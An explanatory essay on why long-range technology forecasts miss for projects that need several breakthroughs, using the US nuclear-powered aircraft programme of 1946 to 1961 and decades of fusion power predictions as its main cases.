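# Why long-range forecasts fail for technologies that need several breakthroughs

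## What these forecasts are, and the two ways they miss

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to build, and when. In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the US National Research Council traced the modern practice to 1945, when a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote a report for the US Army Air Forces on the technology that had come out of the war and the research that should follow. In a 1964 study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an adviser to the Air Force, asked participants to list the scientific breakthroughs they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.

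A long-range forecast predicts something ten or more years ahead. Businesses can mostly manage with forecasts of one to five years. Kott and Perconti (2018) point out in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that armies often need longer ones, because a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first use, and the underlying science often takes another ten years or more.

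A breakthrough is a solution to a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Spending more money or labour on a known method does not count. A multi-breakthrough project works only if several breakthroughs all happen, and fusion power is the usual example. Forecasts of when such projects will finish have often been wrong by decades, sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

### Three kinds of project

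American policy on Alzheimer's disease includes both an easy kind of project and a very hard one. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggested in *National Alzheimer's Project* that the health department might aim to raise the number of nursing assistants with a certificate in dementia care to a set number by a set date. This project would scale up a known method. Colleges already know how to train nursing assistants, and with twice the teachers and classrooms they could train roughly twice as many. The project could still run late, but only for ordinary reasons such as a budget cut or a shortage of applicants.

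The plan's headline goal, which the Obama administration proposed in January 2012, was to have effective ways of treating and preventing Alzheimer's by 2025. Neergaard (2012), in *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025*, reported that existing treatments only eased some symptoms for a while, and that the draft did not explain how to fund the research. Federal research funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias did rise, from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, and it helped produce blood tests for Alzheimer's and the first two approved drugs aimed at slowing its early stage. But in the *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) acknowledged that the year had ended with the disease "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". Officials and outside groups told GAO that progress towards a cure is not predictable.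 More money pays for more trials, but nobody can tell beforehand which will work. These dementias also have varied causes, so one discovery would probably not be enough.

Solar power falls between these kinds of project. In *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017), the US Department of Energy announced that the average price of electricity from large solar plants had reached 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its target for 2020, three years early. The price had started at about 28 cents, according to the department's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*. Battery prices have fallen similarly. Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF puts the average price of a lithium-ion pack at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. McCarthy (2026), in *Chart*, found only one year in that period, 2022, when the price did not fall.

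Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured trend into the future, such as expecting batteries to be cheaper next year because prices have been falling. The National Research Council warns that the method becomes unreliable when whatever drove the trend changes substantially.

These kinds overlap, since cheap solar power also took plenty of invention. But when the goal is a lower price, many small improvements can substitute for one another, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which of them will work out. In a project that needs several breakthroughs, any one unsolved problem can hold up the whole project.

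### What makes a forecast checkable

To score a forecast, a judge needs an event, a date and a probability. The event must be clear enough that two people hoping for opposite outcomes would agree on whether it happened. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts and found both clear and vague ones. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast said "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't say how accurate "reliable" meant, so people can disagree about whether it came true.

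The Alzheimer's goal has the same weakness. HHS words it as "prevent and effectively treat" in one place and "prevent or effectively treat" a page later, and a generous reader might say that the two drugs now on the market meet the second wording. It was also a goal rather than a forecast. Officials called it ambitious from the start and gave no probability of meeting it, and a person can set a target while privately expecting to miss it. The solar target was a goal too. Many of the dates in histories of technology are targets, promises, or lines in a budget request, and a missed target is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a missed prediction.

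Forecasters leave out probabilities more often than any other part of a forecast. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters rarely gave a number for their confidence and often did not mention confidence at all. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because the same phrase can convey very different probabilities. Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get*, listed the ranges for common phrases, and "a real possibility" ran from 22% to 89%.

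If forecasters give numerical probabilities, a judge can measure their calibration, which is how well those probabilities match results. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A single forecast cannot show calibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see about 30% of those events fail to happen.

A sensible starting number for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. The cases the forecaster counts as similar enough form the reference class. Drug development has unusually good data on both. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) followed about 41,000 industry programmes, each testing one drug against one disease, and found that 13.8% of those that entered human trials won approval. For cancer drugs the figure was 3.4%.

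Suppose a forecaster has to judge 100 new cancer drugs. She uses all drugs as the reference class, so she gives each one a 14% chance and expects about 14 approvals. A colleague who uses only cancer drugs gives each about a 3% chance and expects about three. If three are approved, the colleague is well calibrated and the forecaster's estimate is more than four times too high, even though 14% is an accurate base rate for all drugs.

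Even here the base rate depends on how one counts. Wong and colleagues got 13.8% by tracing each programme from start to finish and filling in trials missing from the records. The older method, which multiplies the success rates of the separate trial phases, gave 6.9% on the same data. The estimates differ by a factor of two in a field with tens of thousands of cases. Someone forecasting the first fusion power station has a handful of cases at best, and has to decide whether the station resembles other power stations or other large physics projects.

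### Too early, too late, and never tested

A forecast can name a date that is too early, so the date passes without the technology, or too late, so the technology arrives before people expect it. Early aviation has examples of both. Wilbur Wright, one of the two people best placed to know, told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, as he admitted in a 1908 remark reproduced in Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. The brothers flew in December 1903, so his date was about 48 years too late.

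His French rivals made the opposite mistake. In a 1908 letter to Octave Chanute, a fellow pioneer, Wright wrote that three of them had predicted France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years later it had not. In the same letter, he stood by his own prediction that an independent solution of the flying problem would take at least five years. That January, the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize for flying a circle of more than a kilometre. Whether this refuted Wright's prediction depends on what he meant by a solution.

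The size of Wright's error is known, but the Alzheimer's error is at least a year so far and will keep growing until someone can prevent and treat the disease. Any collection of old forecasts will contain unresolved cases like this one, and a study that leaves them out will make forecasts that were too early look more accurate than they were.

Opinions on which error is more common rest mostly on impressions. The online essay *Futurism's Track Record*, based on wide reading and not a count, says that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what technology will be able to do. It says that people who specialise in predicting the future judge technology's capabilities better but often expect things too soon.

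Sometimes neither error occurs, because the sponsor drops the project before the forecast date, as the US government did with its nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961. The forecast then goes untested. Medical researchers have had to deal with this problem because companies often abandon drugs for reasons unrelated to whether they work. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* separates medical failures, where the drug was unsafe or missed the main aim of its trial, from commercial failures, where development simply stopped for two years or more. Wong and colleagues' 13.8% figure does not separate the two, so a programme whose sponsor gave up after a completed trial lowers the figure just as a failed one does.

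For technology forecasts, every way of handling these cases has problems. Counting a cancelled project as a miss can blame the forecaster for a legislature's vote. Leaving it out biases the record, because sponsors are more likely to cancel projects that are going badly, so some of the likeliest failures go uncounted. Kott and Perconti tried to separate technology from politics by counting a weapon as available once someone had built and tested a working system, even if no army had used it in operations. They also dropped the conditions attached to forecasts. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be possible by 2020 if the research went well enough, they scored the claim that it would be available by 2020. This made the forecasts possible to score, but it held forecasters to a stronger claim than they had made.

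### Why lists of famous failures prove little

Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Lord Kelvin's 1895 claim that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and a 1903 *New York Times* editorial giving mathematicians and mechanics one to ten million years to produce one. Scientific American cites a US communications commissioner who in 1961 saw practically no chance of satellites improving the country's telephone or television service. A reader who knew only these examples would conclude that experts are far too cautious, but would think them far too optimistic after reading a similar list about fusion power.

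Both lessons come from selection bias, because the compiler started from the failures and worked backwards. Five bad forecasts about aviation mean little unless we know how many people made forecasts about aviation. A compiler could find the same five whether 1% or 99% of those people had been wrong. Open Philanthropy noticed selective examples on both sides of the argument, with believers in long-range forecasting listing a few successes and skeptics a few failures.

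Some widely circulated failed predictions were made up or taken out of context, and Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* gives examples. Others are too vague to judge. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of "any significant market share", and lists of failed predictions have regularly included the line ever since. But Ballmer did not say which market he meant or how large a share would be significant. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, which summarises a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market but only 6% of mobile phones worldwide.

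The obvious remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at how they did. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a label based on their stories rather than their accuracy. Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Both methods are fair, but the results disagree. Karnofsky concluded that the track record seems fine, while *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* sums up Luu's verdict as "overall quite bad".

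Some forecasts are hard to score because they are vague. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Karnofsky's essay marks this as incorrect, and a reader objected. "Space travel" could mean a person orbiting the Earth, which happened in 1961, or commercial trips to the Moon, which still aren't available.

Discarding vague forecasts helps, but it also makes the sample smaller and changes its makeup. Kott and Perconti discarded statements such as "growing role of information" before scoring. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* draws on 257 predictions about AI, only 95 of which could be used as predictions of timing. This limits studies of old forecasts, but they at least count both hits and misses.

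### What the evidence has to settle

If the record for multi-breakthrough projects really is poor, the need for several breakthroughs is one possible reason, but there are others. These forecasts look a long way ahead, and distant forecasts tend to be worse whatever their subject. The people who name the dates are often the people asking for the money. Forecasters may also fall for the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects have, which might affect forecasts for a kitchen extension as well as a fusion reactor. Any of these could have spoiled the forecasts even if the projects hadn't needed several breakthroughs.

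Answering it requires comparing projects that face different numbers of unsolved problems but are otherwise alike. Solar power and Alzheimer's both had American government targets for the 2020s, and only solar power, which had a measured trend behind it, met its date. But these are two hand-picked examples, so they have the same defect as a list of famous failures. And if the difficulty of breakthroughs were the whole explanation, technologies would always arrive later than forecast, yet Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years was too long.

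## The nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946 to 1961

Between 1946 and 1961, the United States tried to build a bomber powered by a nuclear reactor. No aircraft flew on reactor power, and nobody built a prototype. The General Accounting Office's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* puts spending through June 1961 at $1,040 million. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) puts the total at about $12 billion in today's money. The case is useful because both enthusiasts and doubters left dated forecasts, and auditors reviewed the files soon after the work stopped.

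### Why the Air Force wanted it, and how it would work

The weight of fuel limits how far a bomber can fly. *Nuclear Propulsion Inspection Talk* (1954), from the US government's aeronautics research agency, NACA, said that one pound of uranium could do the work of two million pounds of gasoline. A bomber with a reactor could take off from the middle of the United States, reach a target anywhere in the world by a roundabout route, and come home without refuelling.

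Colonel Donald Keirn, an engine specialist at the Air Force's Wright Field, was an early enthusiast for nuclear flight. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *A Brief Case History* describes his studies of how a reactor might drive various kinds of engine. In May 1946 the Army Air Force gave a contract for a feasibility study to the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation, whose president, J. Carlton Ward, was also an enthusiast. When a senator asked Ward whether almost any amount of public money for well-planned research on atomic propulsion would be justified, Ward replied that the nation could not afford to do otherwise, according to *NX-2 ANP 1951-1961 Convair Nuclear Propulsion Jet*. Fairchild's study, which cost about $21 million, concluded in 1951 that nuclear flight was technically feasible, a finding in which the aircraft industry had an obvious interest.

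In an ordinary jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot air spins a turbine and rushes out of the back. The turbine drives the compressor. The nuclear version would heat the air with a reactor instead of burning fuel.

Engineers had two ways to heat the engine's air with a reactor. General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which compressed air passed directly through the reactor and picked up heat from the fuel elements, the parts that hold the uranium. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heated the air through radiators inside the engine. These were parallel routes, meaning different ways to solve the same problem, only one of which has to work.

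### How each problem made another harder

After the cancellation, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for reactors, told the auditors that the programme had required many "break-throughs" in materials, reactor concepts, instrumentation, shielding and controls. The AEC was explaining what the country had got for its money, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. But Ellis (1950) described much the same problems in *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft*, a status report answering the Defense Department's questions on behalf of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and expected engineers to solve them. Ellis explained that the main compromise in designing any nuclear aircraft was between the reactor's temperature and the aircraft's weight.

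The shield caused most of the weight problem. A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and the crew needs protection from both. Light materials such as water are best at slowing neutrons, while heavy ones such as lead are best at stopping gamma rays. Neutrons also create new gamma rays inside the shield, so the designer has to work out both how to mix the materials and how much to use.

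In 1948 the AEC commissioned a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known as the Lexington Project, to review the idea of nuclear-powered aircraft. The group assumed a shield four feet thick and six times as dense as water. Such a shield around a reactor core four feet across would weigh 320,000 pounds.

A smaller core reduces the weight of the shield but makes the materials problem worse. On the same assumptions, a core three feet across needs a shield of only about 250,000 pounds. But it has less than half the volume, so each cubic foot must produce about 2.4 times as much heat to give the same power. Either the coolant must carry heat away much faster or the fuel elements must run hotter.

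Each type of coolant posed its own engineering problems. For a plane flying just below the speed of sound at 30,000 feet, the Lexington group estimated a weight of 525,000 pounds if liquid bismuth cooled the reactor, with the surface of the fuel elements at 1,840°F (about 1,000°C). Air carries heat away less well, so an air-cooled plane would weigh 900,000 pounds, about as much as a loaded Boeing 747-400, and its fuel elements would have to run at 2,500°F (about 1,370°C). Running them at 1,830°F would make the plane enormously heavier still. Liquid metal allowed a smaller, cooler reactor, but hot liquid metal corrodes the pipes that carry it. Ellis also thought the metal might pick up radioactive impurities, in which case the plane would need another heat exchanger inside the shield.

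Extra weight then required more power from the reactor. A heavier aircraft needs more thrust and therefore more heat, which requires a larger or hotter core. Flying higher had a similar effect because the air is thinner. The Lexington group calculated that a bismuth-cooled aircraft designed to fly at 49,000 feet would weigh 950,000 pounds.

Engineers could save weight by dividing the shield, putting some of it around the cockpit and less around the reactor. This protected the crew but left the rest of the aircraft in strong radiation, so engineers had to find out how it would affect tyres, oil, insulation and electronics. Mechanics also could not walk up to the plane after it landed. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* describes plans for a hangar where the crew would climb down through a lead-lined hatch into tunnels, while operators in a bunker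 removed the engines by remote control.

The permitted radiation dose also affected the weight. Designers worked to a limit of 25 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) per mission. Ellis pointed out that this allowed a crew member about eight flights in a lifetime, which left little room for training. He suggested a limit of about 5 roentgens a day, which he expected would make the shield appreciably heavier.

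The reactor would also be difficult to control on a bomber, because the machinery that regulates it would have to make fast, precise movements while the aircraft accelerated and turned. Ellis considered boiling coolants, which might remove heat very well, but small changes in their density would make the reactor harder to control.

Radioactive exhaust was another problem. In the direct cycle, air passed over the fuel elements and straight into the atmosphere. During ground tests in Idaho, fuel elements occasionally ruptured or melted and released fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms. Running the fuel hotter to save weight left less margin against such failures.

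A crash could be much worse. In 1957 safety staff in Idaho tried burning a used fuel element to see what would escape, in tests they nicknamed Operation Wiener Roast. The element survived two hours over burning jet fuel almost intact, but melted within ninety seconds in a hotter furnace. The wind shifted, and a faint radioactive cloud drifted back over a neighbouring site. That December a government committee advised against flying over the continental United States with a reactor that could release significant fission products in a crash. A year later the AEC refused to let the Air Force use any of its sites for test flights, so even if the designers solved the reactor's heat problems, they would still need a coastal or island site to test the aircraft.

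General Electric concluded in its final report that combining high performance, low weight and small size had required vast improvements in existing technology. Achieving several breakthroughs is less likely than achieving any one of them. In this program, solving one problem could also change the requirements for solving another. Better heat removal, for example, might allow a lighter shield, or it might involve a coolant that corroded the pipes.

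Because the design problems were connected, progress on one could also make others easier. By 1950 new calculations by the physicist Hans Bethe and others suggested that the 320,000-pound shield might weigh only 220,000 pounds. A lighter shield meant a lighter aircraft that needed less power. Ellis also hoped for better wings than the Lexington group had assumed, and he thought there were now moderately good grounds for expecting a supersonic nuclear plane, which the group had considered unlikely. He argued that each unsolved problem had two or three promising approaches, so a workable design would probably be found. This argument is good for any one problem but weaker for a whole aircraft, because the approaches to different problems had to work together.

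### The first flight stayed about five years away

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Air Force insisted in 1947 that it could demonstrate nuclear flight in five years. Physicists including J. Robert Oppenheimer thought that schedule bordered on lunacy. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for the Lexington review partly to settle the disagreement.

The laboratory's history gives the group's September 1948 forecast as fifteen years and at least $1 billion. *Giving Wings to the Atom*, a chronology of the programme, gives it as fifteen to twenty years and $2 billion. The difference matters for judging the forecast. Accounts also differ on how confident the group was. The Idaho history quotes "a strong probability" that some version of nuclear flight could be achieved, while Ellis, summarising the conclusions fifteen months after the group reported, wrote "a strong possibility", which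 many readers would take to mean a noticeably different level of confidence.

The group also made it a condition that the government provide adequate resources and competent people, and said it could not guarantee success. It added that guided missiles might make an atomic bomber obsolete within fifteen years. Supporters of the aircraft quoted the sentence about a strong probability, while opponents preferred to quote a warning that a crash site would be uninhabitable.

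The table compares the Lexington forecast with other dates for a first nuclear-powered flight. The figures for 1947 and 1961 come from the Idaho history, and those from 1952 to 1960 come from GAO.

| When | Who gave the date | First flight expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Air Force | 1952 | 5 |
| September 1948 | Lexington Project | about 1963, or up to 1968 | 15 to 20 |
| April 1952 | Air Force | 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 |
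| September 1955 | General Electric | second half of 1960 | 5 |
| April 1957 | Air Force | late 1963 or 1964 | about 7 |
| July 1960 | Joint Air Force and AEC office | mid-1965 | 5 |
| Early 1961 | Supporters of the programme | 1963 | 2 |

Only the Lexington forecast was long-range. The others were schedules, and some were conditional. The 1952 proposal said that its date might change with technical progress and funding. Still, in its first formal programme the Air Force aimed for a first flight in late 1956, and by July 1960 the planning date was mid-1965. The date had slipped about eight and a half years in a little over eight years of work.

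People outside the programme were usually more cautious. In 1955 a committee of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board doubted the schedule and suggested that it might slip by three to five years. A Defense Department study group wrote in April 1957 that it would be most unwise to count on a supersonic nuclear bomber by any particular date. President Eisenhower refused to set deadlines in 1958, saying that the aircraft needed materials and techniques beyond existing knowledge and that any date would therefore be somewhat arbitrary.

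But the program's enthusiasm could influence outsiders too. In March 1955 a review group spent two days visiting General Electric and Oak Ridge and came back thinking that a useful military aircraft had become more likely. The AEC also announced that year that the promise of nuclear flight had "considerably brightened", according to TIME's *A-Planes A-Coming*.

### What the engineers managed to do

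The engineers did run a jet engine on heat from a reactor. In November 1954 Oak Ridge operated a small experimental reactor, the first known to have produced power at the temperatures that turbojets need. General Electric then tested reactors with modified jet engines in the Idaho desert, and around New Year 1956 its first Heat Transfer Reactor Experiment ran one of these engines on nuclear heat alone.

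The test was a real achievement, but the engineers made no attempt to meet the hardest requirement, which was to limit the weight and size of the apparatus. It weighed eighty tons and travelled on a railway dolly behind a shielded locomotive. The reactor also produced more gamma radiation than expected, which meant a heavier shield unless somebody found another solution.

A second experiment had an eleven-inch-wide hole through the middle of the reactor, where engineers could test fuel and other materials at up to 2,800°F. The third was closer to an aircraft power plant. It lay horizontally, had a flight-type shield and ran two engines, and by the end of 1960 it could start them without chemical fuel. Between runs, workers replaced the water in the shield with mercury, which one engineer remembered as three-quarters of the non-communist world's supply, to block enough radiation for them to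 return to the assembly sooner.

Convair modified a B-36 bomber to carry a small reactor, which first sustained a chain reaction in flight in September 1955. The bomber made 47 test flights by March 1957, all on its ordinary engines, because the aim was to study shielding. The programme had run engines from a reactor on the ground, but it never did so in flight.

Meanwhile, the programme's aim kept changing. GAO lists eight between April 1952 and March 1961, or one about every thirteen months:

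- **April 1952:** fly a demonstration aircraft.
- **May 1953:** research and develop components, with no date for flight.
- **November 1954:** build a bomber, the Weapon System 125-A, able to make a supersonic dash near its target.
- **January 1957:** develop engines experimentally, with no plan to fly.
- **April 1957:** develop engines with a view to flight again.
- **March 1958:** develop a slower aircraft with military uses.
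- **October 1958:** develop an aircraft that could stay aloft for long periods and launch missiles.
- **July 1959:** go back to research, mainly on high-performance reactors.

General Electric kept planning for a crew. By 1960 it had built a mock-up of a shielded cabin for five people, and dietitians had worked out a five-day menu. On 28 March 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that the chance of a militarily useful nuclear aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". He ended the programme, which had more than 7,000 contractor employees working on it at the time.

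### Materials, management or missiles

The strongest evidence that materials held the programme back comes from the supersonic bomber. Keirn, by then the general in charge, explained in July 1959 that when engineers began designing the reactors in detail, they ran into limits in the physical properties of the available materials. The aircraft's predicted weight rose and its predicted supersonic range fell. The government cancelled the bomber in December 1956, and two Air Force reviews the following year agreed that nobody could build it with existing technology.

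Materials may not have ruled out flight altogether. In May 1959 the AEC's scientific advisers judged that General Electric's direct-cycle engine could be built to power an experimental aircraft. But that July Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, wrote that the programme was still at least four years from a combination of reactor and engine that could "just barely fly", and that the aircraft was unlikely to be militarily useful before about 1970.

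The indirect cycle looked better in theory, but its engineers had less experience to draw on. In November 1959 the AEC noted that nobody had used the cycle's coolant in a reactor and that its structural alloy was still under development. Pratt & Whitney had never built or operated a reactor. Pursuing both cycles had kept the options open, but after thirteen years each still lacked something essential, and the AEC still felt unable to choose between them.

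The programme was badly managed. The AEC asked the Defense Department in December 1948 whether it considered a nuclear aircraft worth having, and did not get an answer until March 1951. An argument over who would be liable for accidents may have delayed some of General Electric's reactor experiments by about eighteen months. Budget cuts in 1953 ended work on a ground-test reactor after the company had made most of the main parts. The Navy wanted a nuclear flying boat and quarrelled with the Air Force over contractors. In 1959 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that at least seven advisory committees had reviewed the programme in a decade, and that contractors still had no clear idea of its direction.

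GAO thought nobody could determine precisely how much delay all this caused. The auditors identified about $17 million spent on facilities that got little or no use and about $3 million on unused designs, together roughly 2% of the total cost. Lost time probably did more damage than the wasted buildings. The auditors mostly examined administration and did not judge whether the changes of aim were reasonable, so they were likely to find more administrative faults than scientific ones.

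Technical trouble also prompted some of the changes. The Air Force told the auditors that the goal had shifted as officials weighed new estimates of what was achievable against what the military needed. The 1953 cuts came during a drive to save money, but an Air Force advisory committee had also recommended halving the programme because the technology and the rate of progress did not justify its size. Even a steadier programme would have had to decide what to do about a supersonic bomber that its materials could not support.

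York thought the real mistake was hurrying. In his view, most of the money had gone into finding materials that could "fly soonest", into turbines, and into buildings that only a flight programme would need, leaving very little for a better reactor. One such building was the Idaho hangar, which cost about $8 million. Contractors finished it in July 1959, seven months after the AEC had ruled out test flights from the site, and no nuclear aircraft ever used it. If York was right, the optimistic dates delayed the aircraft by influencing what people built.

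His opponents, General Electric and the AEC's leaders, reasonably replied that aviation had always advanced by flying imperfect prototypes and improving them. A weak first aircraft might have taught engineers things that ground tests could not. The programme never flew one, so its history doesn't show who was right. But the programme spent years paying for early flight without achieving it, which seems worse than following either policy consistently.

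Meanwhile, the need for the aircraft was disappearing. The Air Force's ballistic missile programme had also begun in about 1946, and a missile did not need to carry a crew home or shield one from a reactor. Ordinary aircraft improved too, and tankers could extend their range by refuelling them in the air. By November 1960 the Air Force described the nuclear aircraft's advantage as endurance without in-flight refuelling. This was a much smaller advantage than being able to reach targets that no other bomber could.

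In 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared a requirement for a nuclear aircraft engine. In June 1959 they still saw considerable potential in the aircraft but could not say what weapon it would be or state a requirement for it. A Pentagon study that summer found that the aircraft would be no substantial improvement over those that burned ordinary fuel. Charles Wilson, one of Eisenhower's defense secretaries, said, "If everything had worked out perfectly, it still would have been a bum airplane." Stephen Schwartz, who led a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons, told Smithsonian Magazine that the aircraft was "never practical".

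Competition from missiles explains the aircraft's cancellation better than its delay. The Air Force's first target date, 1952, and its second, 1956, both passed before the United States had any intercontinental missiles in service. If the engineers had met either date, the aircraft would have had several years to prove useful. The materials problems, made worse by poor management, delayed the aircraft long enough for missiles to catch up. Any project that needs several breakthroughs runs this risk, because the longer it takes, the more chances others have to meet the same need in another way.

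Of the three explanations, materials seem to account for the most. Better management might have produced a feeble test aircraft around 1960, but probably not the bomber the Air Force wanted. Without missiles, the programme might have continued and fallen further behind schedule.

### Was the 1948 forecast wrong?

Kennedy stopped the work twelve and a half years after the Lexington group reported. The dates the Air Force gave in 1947 and 1952 had passed while engineers were still trying to build the aircraft, so those forecasts were too early, even allowing for the cuts of 1953. The Lexington group's date and the Air Force's 1957 forecast of late 1963 or 1964 were both still at least two years away.

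Estimates from the programme's last months give some idea of how accurate the forecast might have been. Supporters told the new administration that a plane could fly in 1963 for another $200 million or less, which would have matched the fifteen-year forecast almost exactly. The July 1960 schedule put the flight in 1965, seventeen years after the report. Kennedy estimated that a first experimental flight would cost at least $1 billion more, for a total above $2 billion. That is twice the lower figure attributed to the Lexington group, which the group had given as a minimum, and close to the higher one.

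These estimates make the forecast look better, because they come from a programme whose dates had slipped by about a year for every year of work. If the slippage had halved after July 1960, to six months for each further year of work, the five remaining years would have become ten. The first flight would then have come in 1970, two years later than even the twenty-year version of the forecast. The Lexington group was far closer than the Air Force had been in 1947 and 1952, but it may still have been too optimistic.

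The forecast's score also depends on what counts as success. The group was fairly confident about "some version" of nuclear flight, which a slow experimental aircraft would have satisfied. York expected a militarily useful aircraft no earlier than about 1970. Scoring the forecast against a working bomber would test a stronger claim than the group had made.

The forecast would look much worse under Kott and Perconti's method, which drops a forecast's conditions. Nobody has yet flown a crewed aircraft on nuclear power, so a prediction of 1963 would now be more than sixty years off. That seems unfair to people who made their forecast depend on continued support and who named, in 1948, the weapon that might make the aircraft unnecessary. The conditional forecast they made was never tested, because its conditions were not met.

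## Fusion power and driverless cars

The US government cancelled the nuclear aircraft, so no one learned when it would have flown. Research on fusion power and driverless cars never stopped, so forecasts about both have had time to fail or come true. Fusion scientists have been predicting dates since the 1950s, and no fusion machine has yet supplied a grid. Car companies made their predictions mostly between 2015 and 2019. They missed their dates, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

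### What a fusion power station needs

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and release a fast neutron. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to be hot enough to become a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons.

Whether the plasma can keep itself hot depends on its temperature, its density and its confinement time, which is how long it would hold its heat if the heating stopped. For deuterium and tritium, the product of the three has to reach roughly 3 × 10²¹, with temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one is about 11.6 million °C), density in nuclei per cubic metre and time in seconds. A plasma at 150 million °C with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for a little over two seconds. A laser machine holds its fuel together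 for only about a tenth of a billionth of a second, so it has to crush the fuel to many times the density of lead. The three quantities are also hard to raise together, because heating a plasma harder usually makes it leak heat faster.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 192 lasers at a fuel capsule and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from roughly 2 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The facility's best shot by 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules, about a fiftieth of that electricity. Most power-station designs hold the plasma with magnets instead, and no magnetic machine has yet produced more fusion power than its heating put in. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced about two-thirds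 as much fusion power as its heating put in.

The engineering is further behind. Neutrons carry about four-fifths of the energy from the fusion reaction. Magnets cannot steer them, so they hit the walls, damaging the metal and making it radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that one failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant for months of repairs.

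A fusion power station would also need tritium, a fuel that barely occurs in nature and loses half its stock to decay in about twelve years. A station producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own by bombarding lithium with neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and yields one neutron. Some neutrons inevitably miss the lithium, so designers add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when struck. So far engineers have bred tritium only in the laboratory.

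As in the nuclear aircraft, a solution to one problem can aggravate another. A thicker steel wall lasts longer but absorbs more of the neutrons that must reach the lithium. Stronger magnets allow a smaller and perhaps cheaper machine, but the neutrons then wear out its smaller wall sooner. Nobody can say what the electricity will cost until engineers settle these compromises. The electricity must also flow steadily for utilities to buy it. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of ITER, the large international fusion experiment in France, expects substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most.

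### Always thirty years away

An old joke says that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to check this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched three databases of research literature for phrases such as "years away" and "always years", followed up references, and collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each publication said fusion was, using the midpoint if it gave a range. They then grouped the estimates by whether they referred to a first plant feeding the grid or a first commercial plant, and fitted a curve to each group.

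The table gives their results for the first plant to feed the grid. The last column is the sum of the wait and the year, with the year counted back from 2022, when their data end.

| Year | Expected wait, in years | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

On these figures, the predicted date moved back by nineteen years in the first decade and ten in the second, and then stopped moving. The expected wait for a commercial plant followed a similar curve, peaking at 53 years in 2001. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is technically wrong and that progress towards fusion is accelerating.

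The data are too weak for that. The 1992 figure depends heavily on a single 1989 publication, which said fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away" and was the only one from before 2000 that concerned a first grid plant. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke itself, as would be expected from a search for "always years". One is a 2011 book written partly to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, and the review counts it as a forecast of fifty years. A straight line through either group shows predicted waits getting shorter, but the slope could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 for the first plant and 0.17 for a commercial one). The curves fit better but still leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

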